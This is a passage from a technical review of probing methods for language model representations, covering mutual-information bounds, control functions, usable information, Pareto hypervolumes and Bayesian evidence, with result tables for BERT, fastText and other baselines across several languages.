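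$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

In the English treebank that Pimentel and colleagues used, the 16 part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits, and their best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's vectors must contain at least 3.38 bits about a word's tag. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.5 bits would show only that they contain at least 3.11. Both bounds are true, but the first is closer to the real value. A more powerful probe can't make the estimate too high, so on this account a simple probe has only disadvantages.

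The best probe in this sense has the lowest loss on unseen text. It may not be the most accurate probe. It may not be the largest either, because a large probe can overfit its training data and have a high loss on new data. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLPs of random size and depth for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data.

Their argument also answers Hewitt and Liang's question of whether a representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has "just learned the task". In the earlier lookup example, the vector only identified the word "hesitantly", and the probe learned the tag from its labels. Knowing the vector still greatly reduces uncertainty about the tag, and mutual information includes that whole reduction, whether the representation or the probe linked the word to its tag. Learning the task means learning which tags go with which vectors,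 and a probe can only do this if the vectors carry information about the tags. Pimentel and colleagues therefore call the choice between the two explanations a false dichotomy.

This reasoning is sound if a probing experiment should measure mutual information. The next result in the same paper makes that premise hard to believe.

### BERT's vectors and the sentence hold the same information

According to the *data-processing inequality*, no computation on a variable can increase the information it contains about something else. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence $S$, so they can't contain more about syntax than the sentence does. If every sentence produces different vectors, it is also possible in principle to compute the sentence back from the vectors, so they can't contain less:

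$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) = I(T;S).$$

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that looking for syntax in BERT's vectors is "nonsensical" when mutual information is the measure, because we know the answer before running the experiment.

The proof assumes that BERT never produces the same vector twice, whether for two sentences or for two positions in one sentence. Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild because there are uncountably many possible vectors but only countably many sentences, which they think makes a repeat infinitely unlikely. Counting alone doesn't prove this, though, because the same counts would hold for a network that gave every sentence the same vector.

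*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) later gave a proof for a different kind of transformer, *decoder-only* models such as GPT-2 and Llama, which read from left to right. The proof treats the network's output as a smooth function of its weights. For any two different prompts, the weights that give both the same final vector form a set with zero volume. Random starting weights therefore have no chance of falling in that set, and gradient descent doesn't move them into it. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs for each model, and found no two alike. They recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly from the activations of a single GPT-2 layer.

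Computers round numbers, which can make different vectors identical. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no identical vectors in Llama 3 or Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Rounding would have to be severe for the assumption to fail often enough to matter.

A more important limit is that in decoder-only models, a word's vector depends only on that word and the ones before it. "Love" gets the same vector in "love is blind" as in "love your neighbour", so a single word's vector doesn't identify the whole sentence. The theorem still holds for the full sequence of vectors, but most probes read only one or two of them. In BERT, every word's vector can depend on the whole sentence, so the assumption is plausible there, though the 2025 proof doesn't cover BERT.

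Nikolaou and colleagues prove their result for untrained networks as well as trained ones. If an untrained transformer also preserves its input, it contains as much information about syntax as a trained one. Following the advice to use the best possible probe would then produce the same score for every such network, trained or not.

### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline for their estimates, so they used a *control function*, which replaces each representation $R$ with something simpler, $\mathbf{c}(R)$, and keeps the labels, whereas a control task replaces the labels and keeps the representations.

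They use control functions that remove the sentence and keep the word. The function first works out which word the vector belongs to, which is possible if all vectors are unique, and then looks up a fixed vector for that word. The *gain* is the information that this removes:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;\mathbf{c}(R)).$$

The label entropy is the same in both terms and cancels out, so the gain equals the uncertainty about the label given $\mathbf{c}(R)$ minus the uncertainty given $R$. By the data-processing inequality, the gain can't be negative. It also equals the conditional mutual information $I(T;R \mid \mathbf{c}(R))$, which is the information about the label that the representation adds to the word's fixed vector. With perfect probes, this would be the information the sentence gives about a tag once we know the word. Pimentel and colleagues point out that this quantity is a property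 of a language such as English or Turkish, not of BERT.

They estimated the gain for multilingual BERT, one network for many languages, by subtracting the loss of the best probe on $R$ from the loss of the best probe on $\mathbf{c}(R)$, using treebanks in eleven languages. One control function looked up each word in fastText, a set of word vectors trained separately for each language. The other, called one-hot, gave each word its own arbitrary starting vector, which changed as the probe trained.

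The probes predicted parts of speech and dependency labels. For dependency labels, they received the vectors of both the word and its grammatical parent. The table shows the probes' losses in bits per label (lower is better) and the gain over fastText. Some gains differ by 0.01 from the difference between the two losses because of rounding.

| Language | Tagging: BERT | fastText | One-hot | Gain over fastText | Dependency labels: BERT | fastText | Gain over fastText |
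|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | −0.03 | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
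| Marathi | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.49 | 0.14 | 1.39 | 1.65 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −0.11 | 1.17 | 1.23 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.93 | −0.00 | 1.09 | 1.31 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.30 |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages for tagging, but in all eleven for dependency labels, where its largest gain was 12%, in English. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that multilingual BERT doesn't seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline does, and that tagging is not a very informative task for probing.

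The 12% figure understates BERT's advantage. It is the gain of 0.55 bits as a share of the label entropy, 4.48 bits, and fastText already accounts for most of that entropy. BERT removes more than half of the one bit that fastText leaves unexplained in English. Accuracy on English dependency labels rises from 78% to 91%, so the probe on BERT makes fewer than half as many mistakes.

### Why a gain can come out negative

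The Turkish tagging gain of −0.13 bits can't be a true value. The fastText vector is a function of the word, and BERT's vector identifies the word, so whatever fastText contains about Turkish tags must also be in BERT's vectors. The true gain and the estimated gain $\hat{\mathcal{G}}$ are related by

$$\mathcal{G} = \hat{\mathcal{G}} + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{BERT}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{fastText}},$$

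where each KL term is how far a probe's loss lies above the lowest possible loss for its input. For the true gain to be zero or more, the BERT probe must have fallen short of its optimum by at least 0.13 bits more than the fastText probe did. (Random variation in the test sentences could account for a little of this.) The Turkish training set has fewer than 38,000 tokens, and Pimentel and colleagues explain that a finite training set makes it hard for a probe to learn which word a BERT vector stands for.

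The same error can affect the positive gains. Pimentel and colleagues estimate in their appendix that knowing a Korean word leaves only 0.14 bits of uncertainty about its tag. The rest of the sentence can't remove more than that, yet the measured gain is 0.27 bits. Pimentel and colleagues warn that 0.14 is an underestimate, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but a badly fitted fastText probe would also produce such a gain.

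In theory, the two baselines also contain the same information about a word's tag, because fastText vectors and one-hot vectors both identify the word, as long as fastText never gives two words the same vector. But in Tamil the probe's loss is 0.47 bits with fastText and 1.57 bits with one-hot vectors. The difference must come from how easily a probe can learn from each. One-hot vectors don't help it with words that are missing from the training data.

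A good probe still gives a valid lower bound, but experimenters mostly want to compare representations, and two lower bounds don't show which of two quantities is larger. In Turkish, the best of 50 probes ranked the representations in the wrong order.

### Are control tasks badly designed?

Pimentel and colleagues agree with Hewitt and Liang that probes need baselines, but they don't think the baseline should be a word list with random labels. One objection is that a control task removes ambiguity, since "love" gets the same label whether it is a noun or a verb. Control tasks are therefore unlike tasks where the label depends mostly on the sentence, which is why some probes had negative selectivity on dependency edges. The objection matters less for tagging, because most words in running text take their usual tag.

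They also point out that a look-up table with no learned parameters solves a control task optimally. If a word occurred in training, the table returns the label it had there, and otherwise it returns the most common label. Its accuracy is

$$1 - (\text{share of unseen tokens}) \times (\text{error rate when guessing}).$$

For the two-sentence example in the section on selectivity, this is $1 - 0.6 \times 6/7$, or 49%, the same ceiling Hewitt and Liang derived.

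Hewitt and Liang wanted a task that only memorising can solve, so this isn't a flaw in the design. The table also has an advantage over a probe, because it receives the word itself instead of a vector. For real probes on ELMo, the difficulty of the control task varied a lot with the probe and the layer. Although the table has no learned parameters, it stores a label for every word type, so Alice would need many bits to send it to Bob.

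The most interesting objection to selectivity is that it penalises memorisation, which a good theory of linguistic competence has to include because people learn words one at a time. But selectivity penalises memorisation by the probe, which learns from the experimenter's labels after the network has finished training. A network that has itself memorised which words are nouns, and places them close together, will score well. The objection is fairer when experimenters compare layers, because encoding word identity lowers a layer's selectivity, and word identity is surely part of representing a sentence.

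Pimentel and colleagues also reinterpret two of Hewitt and Liang's examples in favour of selectivity. In one, an MLP mistook names such as "Systems" for plural proper nouns more often than a linear probe did. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP is more accurate overall, so it should mislead experimenters less often. But its overall lead was tiny, so this is a weak reason to trust the MLP more.

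In the other example, an MLP probe was no more accurate at tagging from ELMo's layer 2 than from a baseline, but its selectivity was much higher on layer 2. Pimentel and colleagues describe the baseline as ELMo's word vectors, but it was an untrained LSTM running on top of those vectors. They recommend a more complex probe to reveal what layer 2 has learned. If the untrained LSTM also gives every word in context a unique vector, their theorem implies that a better probe would instead bring the two scores closer together, because both sets of vectors hold the same information. Only the simpler, linear probe was slightly more accurate on layer 2. Pimentel and colleagues grant that the linear result may mean that the information is more accessible in ELMo, which is what most experimenters would like to know.

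### Do control tasks and control functions measure the same thing?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two sides. They rearranged the bound into

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

and observed that a low loss can result from high mutual information or from a low KL term. They identify the first with a representation that is rich in linguistic knowledge and the second with a probe that has learned the task. On this reading, Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy is valid after all.

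The KL term can't be negative, so a low loss always requires high mutual information. Even a probe that has learned everything it can from an uninformative representation will have a high loss. But when an experimenter compares two losses, either the mutual information or the KL term could be responsible for the difference. In the Turkish results, fastText's advantage over BERT came entirely from the KL terms.

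Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that the two baselines are equivalent. They measure selectivity by loss instead of accuracy, as the loss on the control task minus the loss on the real one. This equals the mutual information minus an error,

$$\Delta = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) - \mathrm{KL}(p_c \,\|\, q_c) + \text{constant},$$

where $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the true probabilities and the probe's probabilities for the control. The error in the estimated gain has the same form without the constant. Both estimates are therefore good if the probe falls short of its optimum by about the same amount on the control as on the real task.

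The proof that the remaining difference between the errors is irrelevant assumes perfect randomisation. The control task's labels must be independent of the vectors, and the control function's new vectors must be independent of the labels. Neither original method meets this condition. Hewitt and Liang's random tags depend on the word, which a probe can recognise from the vector, so a perfect probe would have almost no loss on known words. The control loss is then almost entirely the KL term, and it reflects how badly the probe memorises, which is what a control task is meant to measure. The control functions of Pimentel and colleagues preserve the word's identity, which determines most tags. The two errors have the same form, but the proof of equivalence covers only a kind of randomisation that would make both baselines much less useful.

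The experiments don't establish that selectivity and gain are equivalent either. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on multilingual BERT to tag English, French and Spanish, using more than 10,000 combinations of settings, and ranked the combinations by each criterion. The rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They describe this as high agreement because it is about as strong as the correlation between the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion. But those correlations are also tiny, between 0.06 and 0.18. Even at 0.16, a probe's rank on one criterion is almost no help in predicting its rank on the other.

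The criteria agreed better on rough rules for choosing a probe. Both gave better scores to probes with a little weight decay, and to probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units than to larger probes or those with no hidden layer. On ELMo, by contrast, the linear probe was the most selective.

### Information that a limited probe can use

Pimentel and colleagues accept that syntactic information may be easier to extract from BERT than from the sentence itself. They don't attempt a rigorous definition of *ease of extraction*, but say future research should concentrate on one. The number of layers in a probe isn't an adequate measure, because an MLP with a single hidden layer can represent any reasonable function if the layer is large enough. Their negative gains also show the need for a definition, since a theory without one can't explain why fastText did better than BERT in Turkish.

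They mention one possible exception to their claim that nobody had tried, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), published the same year. It opens with the example of an encrypted message. The message and its decrypted text are equally informative when measured by mutual information, because someone with unlimited computing power could break the code. For anyone else, only the decrypted text is useful.

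Their solution is to limit who is doing the predicting. They choose a *predictive family* $\mathcal{V}$, a set of functions that turn an input into probabilities for the labels, such as all linear probes. The family must also allow a predictor to ignore its input. The uncertainty about $Y$ given $X$ is then the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach, and *usable information* is the amount by which having $X$ reduces it:

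$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

Here $\varnothing$ means no input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ is a family of linear functions that predict a number with fixed Gaussian noise, usable information is proportional to the $R^2$ of a linear regression.

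Computation can create usable information, so usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. Decrypting a message makes its contents usable to a reader, and a network can similarly turn a sentence into vectors from which a linear probe can predict parts of speech. Hewitt and colleagues describe a function that assigns a unique whole number to every sentence. Those numbers contain as much mutual information about syntax as BERT's vectors do, but hardly anyone could use them.

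If the question is how much information a linear probe can use, a good linear probe is the right choice, because a deep MLP measures something else. Xu and colleagues also prove that, if the losses are bounded, the gap between the estimate and the true value is probably no larger than a term for the complexity of the probe family plus one that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Simple families therefore give more reliable estimates, whereas an experimenter who uses a deep MLP to bound mutual information doesn't know how far the bound is from the true value. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies usable information to comparing representations, and notes that a representation can have high total information about a label but low usable information if the encoding is highly nonlinear.

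The conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues, which gives the word vector $B$ to both probes, applies the same theory to baselines. It estimates the usable information that a representation $\phi(X)$ adds to the baseline. This is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach with $B$ alone, minus the lowest that any can reach with $B$ and $\phi(X)$ together. They remark that the gain, although it is conditional information in theory, amounts in practice to the usual method of subtracting one probe's performance from another's. With unlimited probes there is no difference, since BERT's vector already contains the word. With limited ones there can be. On ELMo, conditioning on the word vectors cut layer 1's lead over layer 2 to almost nothing for finer, English-specific part-of-speech tags (0.21 bits against 0.20).

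In principle, conditional probing would also have avoided the impossible Turkish result. A probe given both the fastText and BERT vectors can ignore the BERT vector, so the best such probe can't have a higher loss than the best probe on fastText alone. A negative score would then indicate poor training or a small dataset, rather than a BERT vector from which the word is hard to recover.

Measuring usable information leaves open which family of probes to use. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid saying which family is correct, and treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. The measure also doesn't distinguish lookup from other ways of reducing loss. A linear probe can memorise the tags of many common words, and the resulting drop in loss counts as usable information. Conditioning on the word vector removes the effect of looking up single words, but not word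 pairs or topics.

However, the family of probes needs some limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues, including Pimentel, studied a related method in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), which maps a network's activations to the steps of an algorithm. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, including unique activations for every input, an arbitrarily complex map can match any network to any algorithm. They also tested Pythia language models on completing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. A powerful nonlinear map perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to randomly initialised models, which can't do the task at all. With a linear map, the match improved roughly as the model learned the task and became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. They write that probing researchers never resolved how to weigh a probe's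 complexity against its accuracy.

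## Can accuracy and simplicity be combined in one score?

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) recommends training many probes on a representation, measuring each one's accuracy and complexity, and scoring the representation by the best trade-offs between the two. Experimenters who always use the most accurate probe may, in theory, be unable to tell a trained network from an untrained one, and those who insist on a simple probe have to decide what counts as simple. Pimentel had argued for the most accurate probe in a paper published earlier in 2020.

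### A frontier with four probes

A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no competing probe is both more accurate and less complex. Suppose an experimenter trains four probes on one representation and measures their complexity on a scale from 0 to 200:

| Probe | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70% |
| B | 80 | 90% |
| C | 120 | 85% |
| D | 160 | 95% |

Probe B is simpler and more accurate than C, which rules out C. A, B and D form the *Pareto frontier*, because both complexity and accuracy increase from A to B to D.

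The *Pareto hypervolume* is the area under this frontier. At each level of complexity, the height is the accuracy of the best probe at or below that level. Here the height is 0 up to complexity 40, then 0.70 up to 80, 0.90 up to 160 and 0.95 up to 200:

$$0.70 \times 40 + 0.90 \times 80 + 0.95 \times 40 = 138.$$

Dividing by 200 gives a score of 0.69.

A second representation has only two probes, one with complexity 20 and 75% accuracy and one with complexity 60 and 80% accuracy. Its area is $0.75 \times 40 + 0.80 \times 140 = 142$, for a score of 0.71. It beats the first representation even though its best probe is 15 points less accurate, because its probes do well at low complexity.

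This ranking depends on where the complexity scale ends. If the experimenter extends it to 400, the first representation scores 0.82 and the second 0.76. The order flips when the scale ends at about 227. Some complexity measures have no natural maximum, so the experimenter has to pick one. Pimentel and colleagues recommend publishing the frontier along with the hypervolume, since a single number hides the trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

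### Rank, nuclear norm and shuffled labels

The first two complexity measures apply to linear probes, whose weights form a matrix $W$. Any matrix has a list of *singular values* $\sigma_i$, which measure how strongly it stretches its input along different directions. The *rank* is the number of singular values that aren't zero. The *nuclear norm* is their sum:

$$\|W\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(W).$$

A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0 has rank 2 and nuclear norm 4. Halving all its weights leaves the rank at 2 but reduces the norm to 2.

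Pimentel and colleagues limited the rank by writing the matrix $W$ as a product of two smaller ones, as Hewitt and Liang had done. To limit the nuclear norm, they added $\lambda\|W\|_*$ to the training loss and varied $\lambda$ from probe to probe. The rank limit restricts which functions the probe can represent, while the norm penalty leaves all linear functions available but makes training favour those with small weights.

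The third measure, which also works for MLPs, is the accuracy a probe reaches on its own training tokens when it is trained on shuffled labels. Because "the" can have a different label each time it occurs, the probe has to memorise individual tokens, whereas in Hewitt and Liang's control task a word keeps its random label everywhere and the probe is scored on new text. Shuffling the words as well changed the English hypervolumes for tagging and dependency labels by at most 0.01.

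### Why one-hot vectors win with the simplest probes

Pimentel and colleagues probed for parts of speech and dependency labels in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, fixed random word vectors, and the one-hot baseline from Pimentel's earlier paper, whose word vectors change as the probe trains. For each combination of language, task and representation, they trained 50 linear probes with a norm penalty, 50 with a rank limit, and 50 MLPs with zero to five hidden layers.

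Among the simplest probes, those with the smallest nuclear norms, one-hot vectors gave the best accuracy in every language. For tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, either one-hot or fastText vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity. In English, one-hot vectors were most accurate with the simplest probes, and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, was most accurate with the rest. Anyone who trusted only simple probes would conclude that one-hot vectors, which only identify each word, encode more grammar than BERT. Pimentel and colleagues call this conclusion nonsensical.

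They attribute the result to how well a word's identity alone predicts the labels in these tasks. A lookup table of each word's most common tag gets 72% to 87% of tags right, depending on the language, and a similar table for pairs of words gets 58% to 68% of dependency labels right. A very simple probe can't use much beyond the word's identity, and one-hot vectors encode that identity most directly.

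The way the one-hot vectors were trained probably also contributes. The norm penalty applies to the probe's matrix but not to the word vectors. If training doubles every word vector and halves the matrix, the predictions stay the same and the nuclear norm falls by half. The vectors can therefore store much of what a probe would otherwise have to memorise, without adding to its measured complexity. The fixed random vectors can't do this, and in English tagging their hypervolume under the nuclear norm is 0.63, compared with 0.85 for one-hot vectors.

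Pimentel and colleagues write that random vectors also almost always beat BERT when only simple probes are considered. Their hypervolumes don't show this, since fixed random vectors score lowest with both measures for linear probes, in every language and on both tasks. When complexity is measured by how well a probe memorises shuffled labels, one-hot's trainable vectors lower its score, presumably because they help the probe memorise. For tagging, one-hot's hypervolume then equals that of the random vectors in English and is lower in the other four languages.

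Baselines that use only the words are still a useful check. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes linear probes for moral distinctions in language models, some of which must beat a classifier based on weighted word counts by at least ten points, a margin that is also the experimenters' choice.

### Full dependency parsing

Pimentel and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the tasks. Tagging and dependency labelling treat each word or pair of words separately, whereas BERT became popular for its results on much harder problems. They therefore tried full dependency parsing, which is much like Hewitt and Liang's edge prediction. Their probe passes each word's vector through two MLPs, one for the word as a possible parent and one for the word as a dependent, then scores every pair. They removed the recurrent network that such parsers usually include, so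 any information about context must come from the representation.

The table shows hypervolumes with shuffled-label accuracy as the measure of complexity.

| Representation | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| fastText | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| One-hot | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

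In English, BERT's lead over fastText is 0.17, compared with 0.04 for tagging and 0.11 for dependency labels under the same measure. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that contextual representations encode much more syntax than word vectors, and that researchers should probe with harder tasks. In Marathi, however, fastText is slightly ahead.

On the harder task of parsing, one-hot vectors were again best for the simplest probes when the probes were linear and the nuclear norm measured complexity. BERT's clearer lead in the table therefore depends on the measure and the kind of probe as well as on the task.

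### Bayesian evidence

The hypervolume has no fixed exchange rate between accuracy and complexity. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, express both as probabilities. They treat a representation $R$ and a probe specification $P$ as one model. The specification consists of the probe's design and a prior over its weights $\theta$. The *evidence* is the probability that this model would produce the correct labels $y$ for the text $x$:

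$$p(y \mid x, R, P) = \int p(y \mid R(x), \theta)\, p(\theta \mid P)\, d\theta.$$

In principle, one could compute the evidence by repeatedly drawing weights from the prior and averaging the probability that the untrained probe gives the correct labels. A representation's score is the highest evidence that any specification under consideration achieves with it.

Suppose ten words can each be a noun or a verb, which allows 1,024 labellings. A rigid probe can produce only two of them, all nouns or all verbs. If neither is correct, its evidence is zero. A moderately flexible probe can produce 16 labellings with equal probability, including the correct one, so its evidence is 1/16. An expressive probe can produce all 1,024 with equal probability, so its evidence is 1/1,024. After training, the expressive probe may fit the labels perfectly, but it could have fitted any other labels just as well.

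The negative base-2 logarithm of the evidence is also a description length, the number of bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels if they have agreed on the probe's design and prior. She needs 4 bits with the moderate probe and 10 with the expressive one, and 10 is as many as she would need without a probe. Voita and Titov's variational code gives an upper limit on the description length for the prior they use. Their online code approximates the same length, but it trains one probe per block instead of averaging over all plausible weights.

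Immer and colleagues let each representation have its own best probe. Alice would need few extra bits to allow for this. Li and colleagues describe a code that mixes the predictions of $K$ probes. If all the probes start with equal weight, this code is at most $\log_2 K$ bits longer than the best probe's code, which is less than two bits for three probe designs.

The integral can't be computed exactly for an MLP, so Immer and colleagues approximate it using a bell-shaped distribution centred on the trained weights. They use linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, and tune the strength of weight decay for each layer to maximise the evidence. Strong weight decay corresponds to a narrow prior around zero.

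### What happened on 28 tasks

Immer and colleagues tested the evidence on 28 tasks. The single-word tasks covered parts of speech, tense, number and case in six languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Turkish. Other tasks covered dependency labels. Four English tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, used whole sentences or passages.

Random representations never had higher evidence than pretrained ones. The best probe for the random representations was always linear, and it seems to have predicted only the most common label. But Immer et al. drew a new random vector for every token, so the vector didn't identify the word, whereas the untrained baselines that had done surprisingly well in earlier studies preserved word identity. Immer et al.'s other baseline, which gives each word type a fixed random vector, is closer to those untrained baselines, and it did better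 than the purely random one.

For BERT and the other informative representations, the best probe for words and dependency labels usually had at least one hidden layer. On two of the four sentence tasks, a linear probe was best for every representation, but the evidence was barely higher than for random vectors. Immer and colleagues suspect that these probes mostly predicted the majority label, perhaps because averaging a passage's word vectors loses too much information.

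Multilingual BERT had higher evidence than fastText on dependency labels in every language, and on case in every language except Turkish. FastText was better on tense, and on all the word-level tasks in Turkish. Turkish builds words by stringing endings together, and Immer and colleagues think fastText has an advantage there because it builds its word vectors from pieces of words.

They also found that a linear probe for German tags overfitted BERT's vectors when weight decay was too weak. In English tagging, when they allowed a separate weight decay for each weight, some weights went almost to zero for every representation. Voita and Titov's pruned MLPs had similarly lost most of their weights.

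### How far the prior can move the score

Immer and colleagues write that the Pareto approach depends on the choice of a complexity metric, but theirs does not. The model evidence determines how to trade fit against complexity, because it measures both in the same unit. However, its measure of complexity comes from the prior, and the experimenter chooses the kind of prior.

In principle, the prior can move the evidence a very long way. Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing*, show that for fixed data,

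$$\min_\theta p(y \mid \theta) \le \text{evidence} \le \max_\theta p(y \mid \theta),$$

and that the prior determines where in this range the evidence lies. If Alice and Bob agree on a prior concentrated on the weights that best fit these particular labels, the probe costs no bits, however much it has memorised. Pimentel and colleagues make the same complaint about description length, that an experimenter can "hack" the prior to favour certain probes. A prior fixed before anyone sees the labels rules out this kind of cheating.

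Even an honest prior affects the score. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, use the approximation

$$\text{evidence} \approx p(y \mid \hat\theta) \times \frac{\text{width of the distribution after training}}{\text{width of the prior}}$$

for a single weight, where $\hat\theta$ is its best value. If the data already determine the weight, making the prior ten times wider hardly changes the probe's predictions but adds about 3.3 bits. If the labels determined all of the roughly 46,000 weights of a linear tagging probe on ELMo, the wider prior would add about 150 kilobits, more than the whole variational code for the real tags on layer 1 (85 kilobits). In practice, many weights would stay close to the prior and cost much less.

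A score that combines accuracy and simplicity can rank the wrong model first. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a curve made up of nine frequencies, then fitted one model with three frequencies and another with nine. The nine-frequency model fitted much better, but its log evidence, for which higher is better, was 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the simpler model. The simpler model kept its lead until there were almost 300 points. When they gave the nine-frequency model a prior under which high frequencies were likely to be weak, as they were in the data, it fitted about as well as before and had higher evidence.

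They found the same sensitivity in 25 image networks. With a narrow prior, networks with higher evidence tended to be more accurate. With wider priors, this correlation became negative, although the accuracies hardly changed. Tuning the prior made the correlation positive again, especially with a separate setting for each layer, as in Immer and colleagues' probes. With a single setting for the whole network, the correlation was still negative among the convolutional networks. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that there is no general recipe for how many settings to tune.

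Their main objection is that the evidence can be a bad guide to accuracy on new data, partly because it counts predictions made when the model has seen few examples. They suggest leaving those predictions out. That would suit an experimenter who wants the best predictor, but probing researchers who want to know how easily a property can be extracted have a reason to count them. *On Bayesian Model Selection*, a response to the paper in ICLR Blogposts, reports that even the version without early predictions sometimes fails to predict performance on new data in a simple linear regression. The post concludes that the right criterion depends on the purpose.

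### How much data to include

The ranking can also change with the size of the dataset. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with labels that depend on whether the number of 1s among certain bits of a string is odd or even. One representation is the correct label with some random errors, and the other is the raw string.

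If the strings have 100 bits and 10% of the noisy labels are wrong, a probe on the noisy labels is right 90% of the time from the start and needs about 0.47 bits per label. A probe on the raw strings that can solve linear equations guesses, at one bit per label, until it has seen about 100 independent examples, and is always right after that. The raw strings therefore give better accuracy after about 100 examples, but the noisy labels give a shorter total code until about 213.

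To remove this dependence, Whitney and colleagues ask the experimenter to choose an acceptable loss, or tolerance, $\varepsilon$. One of their scores is the number of examples the probe needs to reach that loss, and the other adds up the loss above $\varepsilon$ as the probe learns. In the example, the noisy labels meet a tolerance of 0.5 bits per label immediately, while the raw strings accumulate about 50 bits of loss above it. The noisy labels never reach a tolerance of 0.2, so the raw strings score better there. The scores depend on the chosen tolerance instead of on how much data the experimenter has.

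### Rankings that survive a change of measure

The hypervolumes in *Pareto Probing* show how much the choice of complexity measure matters for real representations. Each cell gives the BERT score, then the fastText score. Scores in different columns are not comparable because their scales differ.

| Language | Tags: norm | Tags: rank | Tags: shuffled labels | Dependency labels: norm | Dependency labels: rank | Dependency labels: shuffled labels |
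|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.68 |
| English | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.87 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.69 |
| Finnish | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.72 |
| Marathi | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.46 / 0.46 |
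| Turkish | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.60 |

For Finnish tags, fastText wins when probe complexity is measured by nuclear norm and BERT wins when it is measured by rank, although both measures apply to linear probes on the same vectors. For Marathi tags, BERT wins on both of those measures, but fastText wins clearly when complexity is measured by how well probes memorise shuffled labels. That last comparison also changes the set of probes by including MLPs. The order changes for Basque too, but the scores are so close that this may be noise.

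RoBERTa also scores well behind BERT on English dependency labels under the nuclear norm (0.79 against 0.87), whereas the two tie under the other measures. The scale of their activations may explain the gap. If one network's activations are half as large as the other's, a linear probe needs weights twice as large to make the same predictions, which doubles its nuclear norm but doesn't change its rank. Pimentel and colleagues don't test this explanation.

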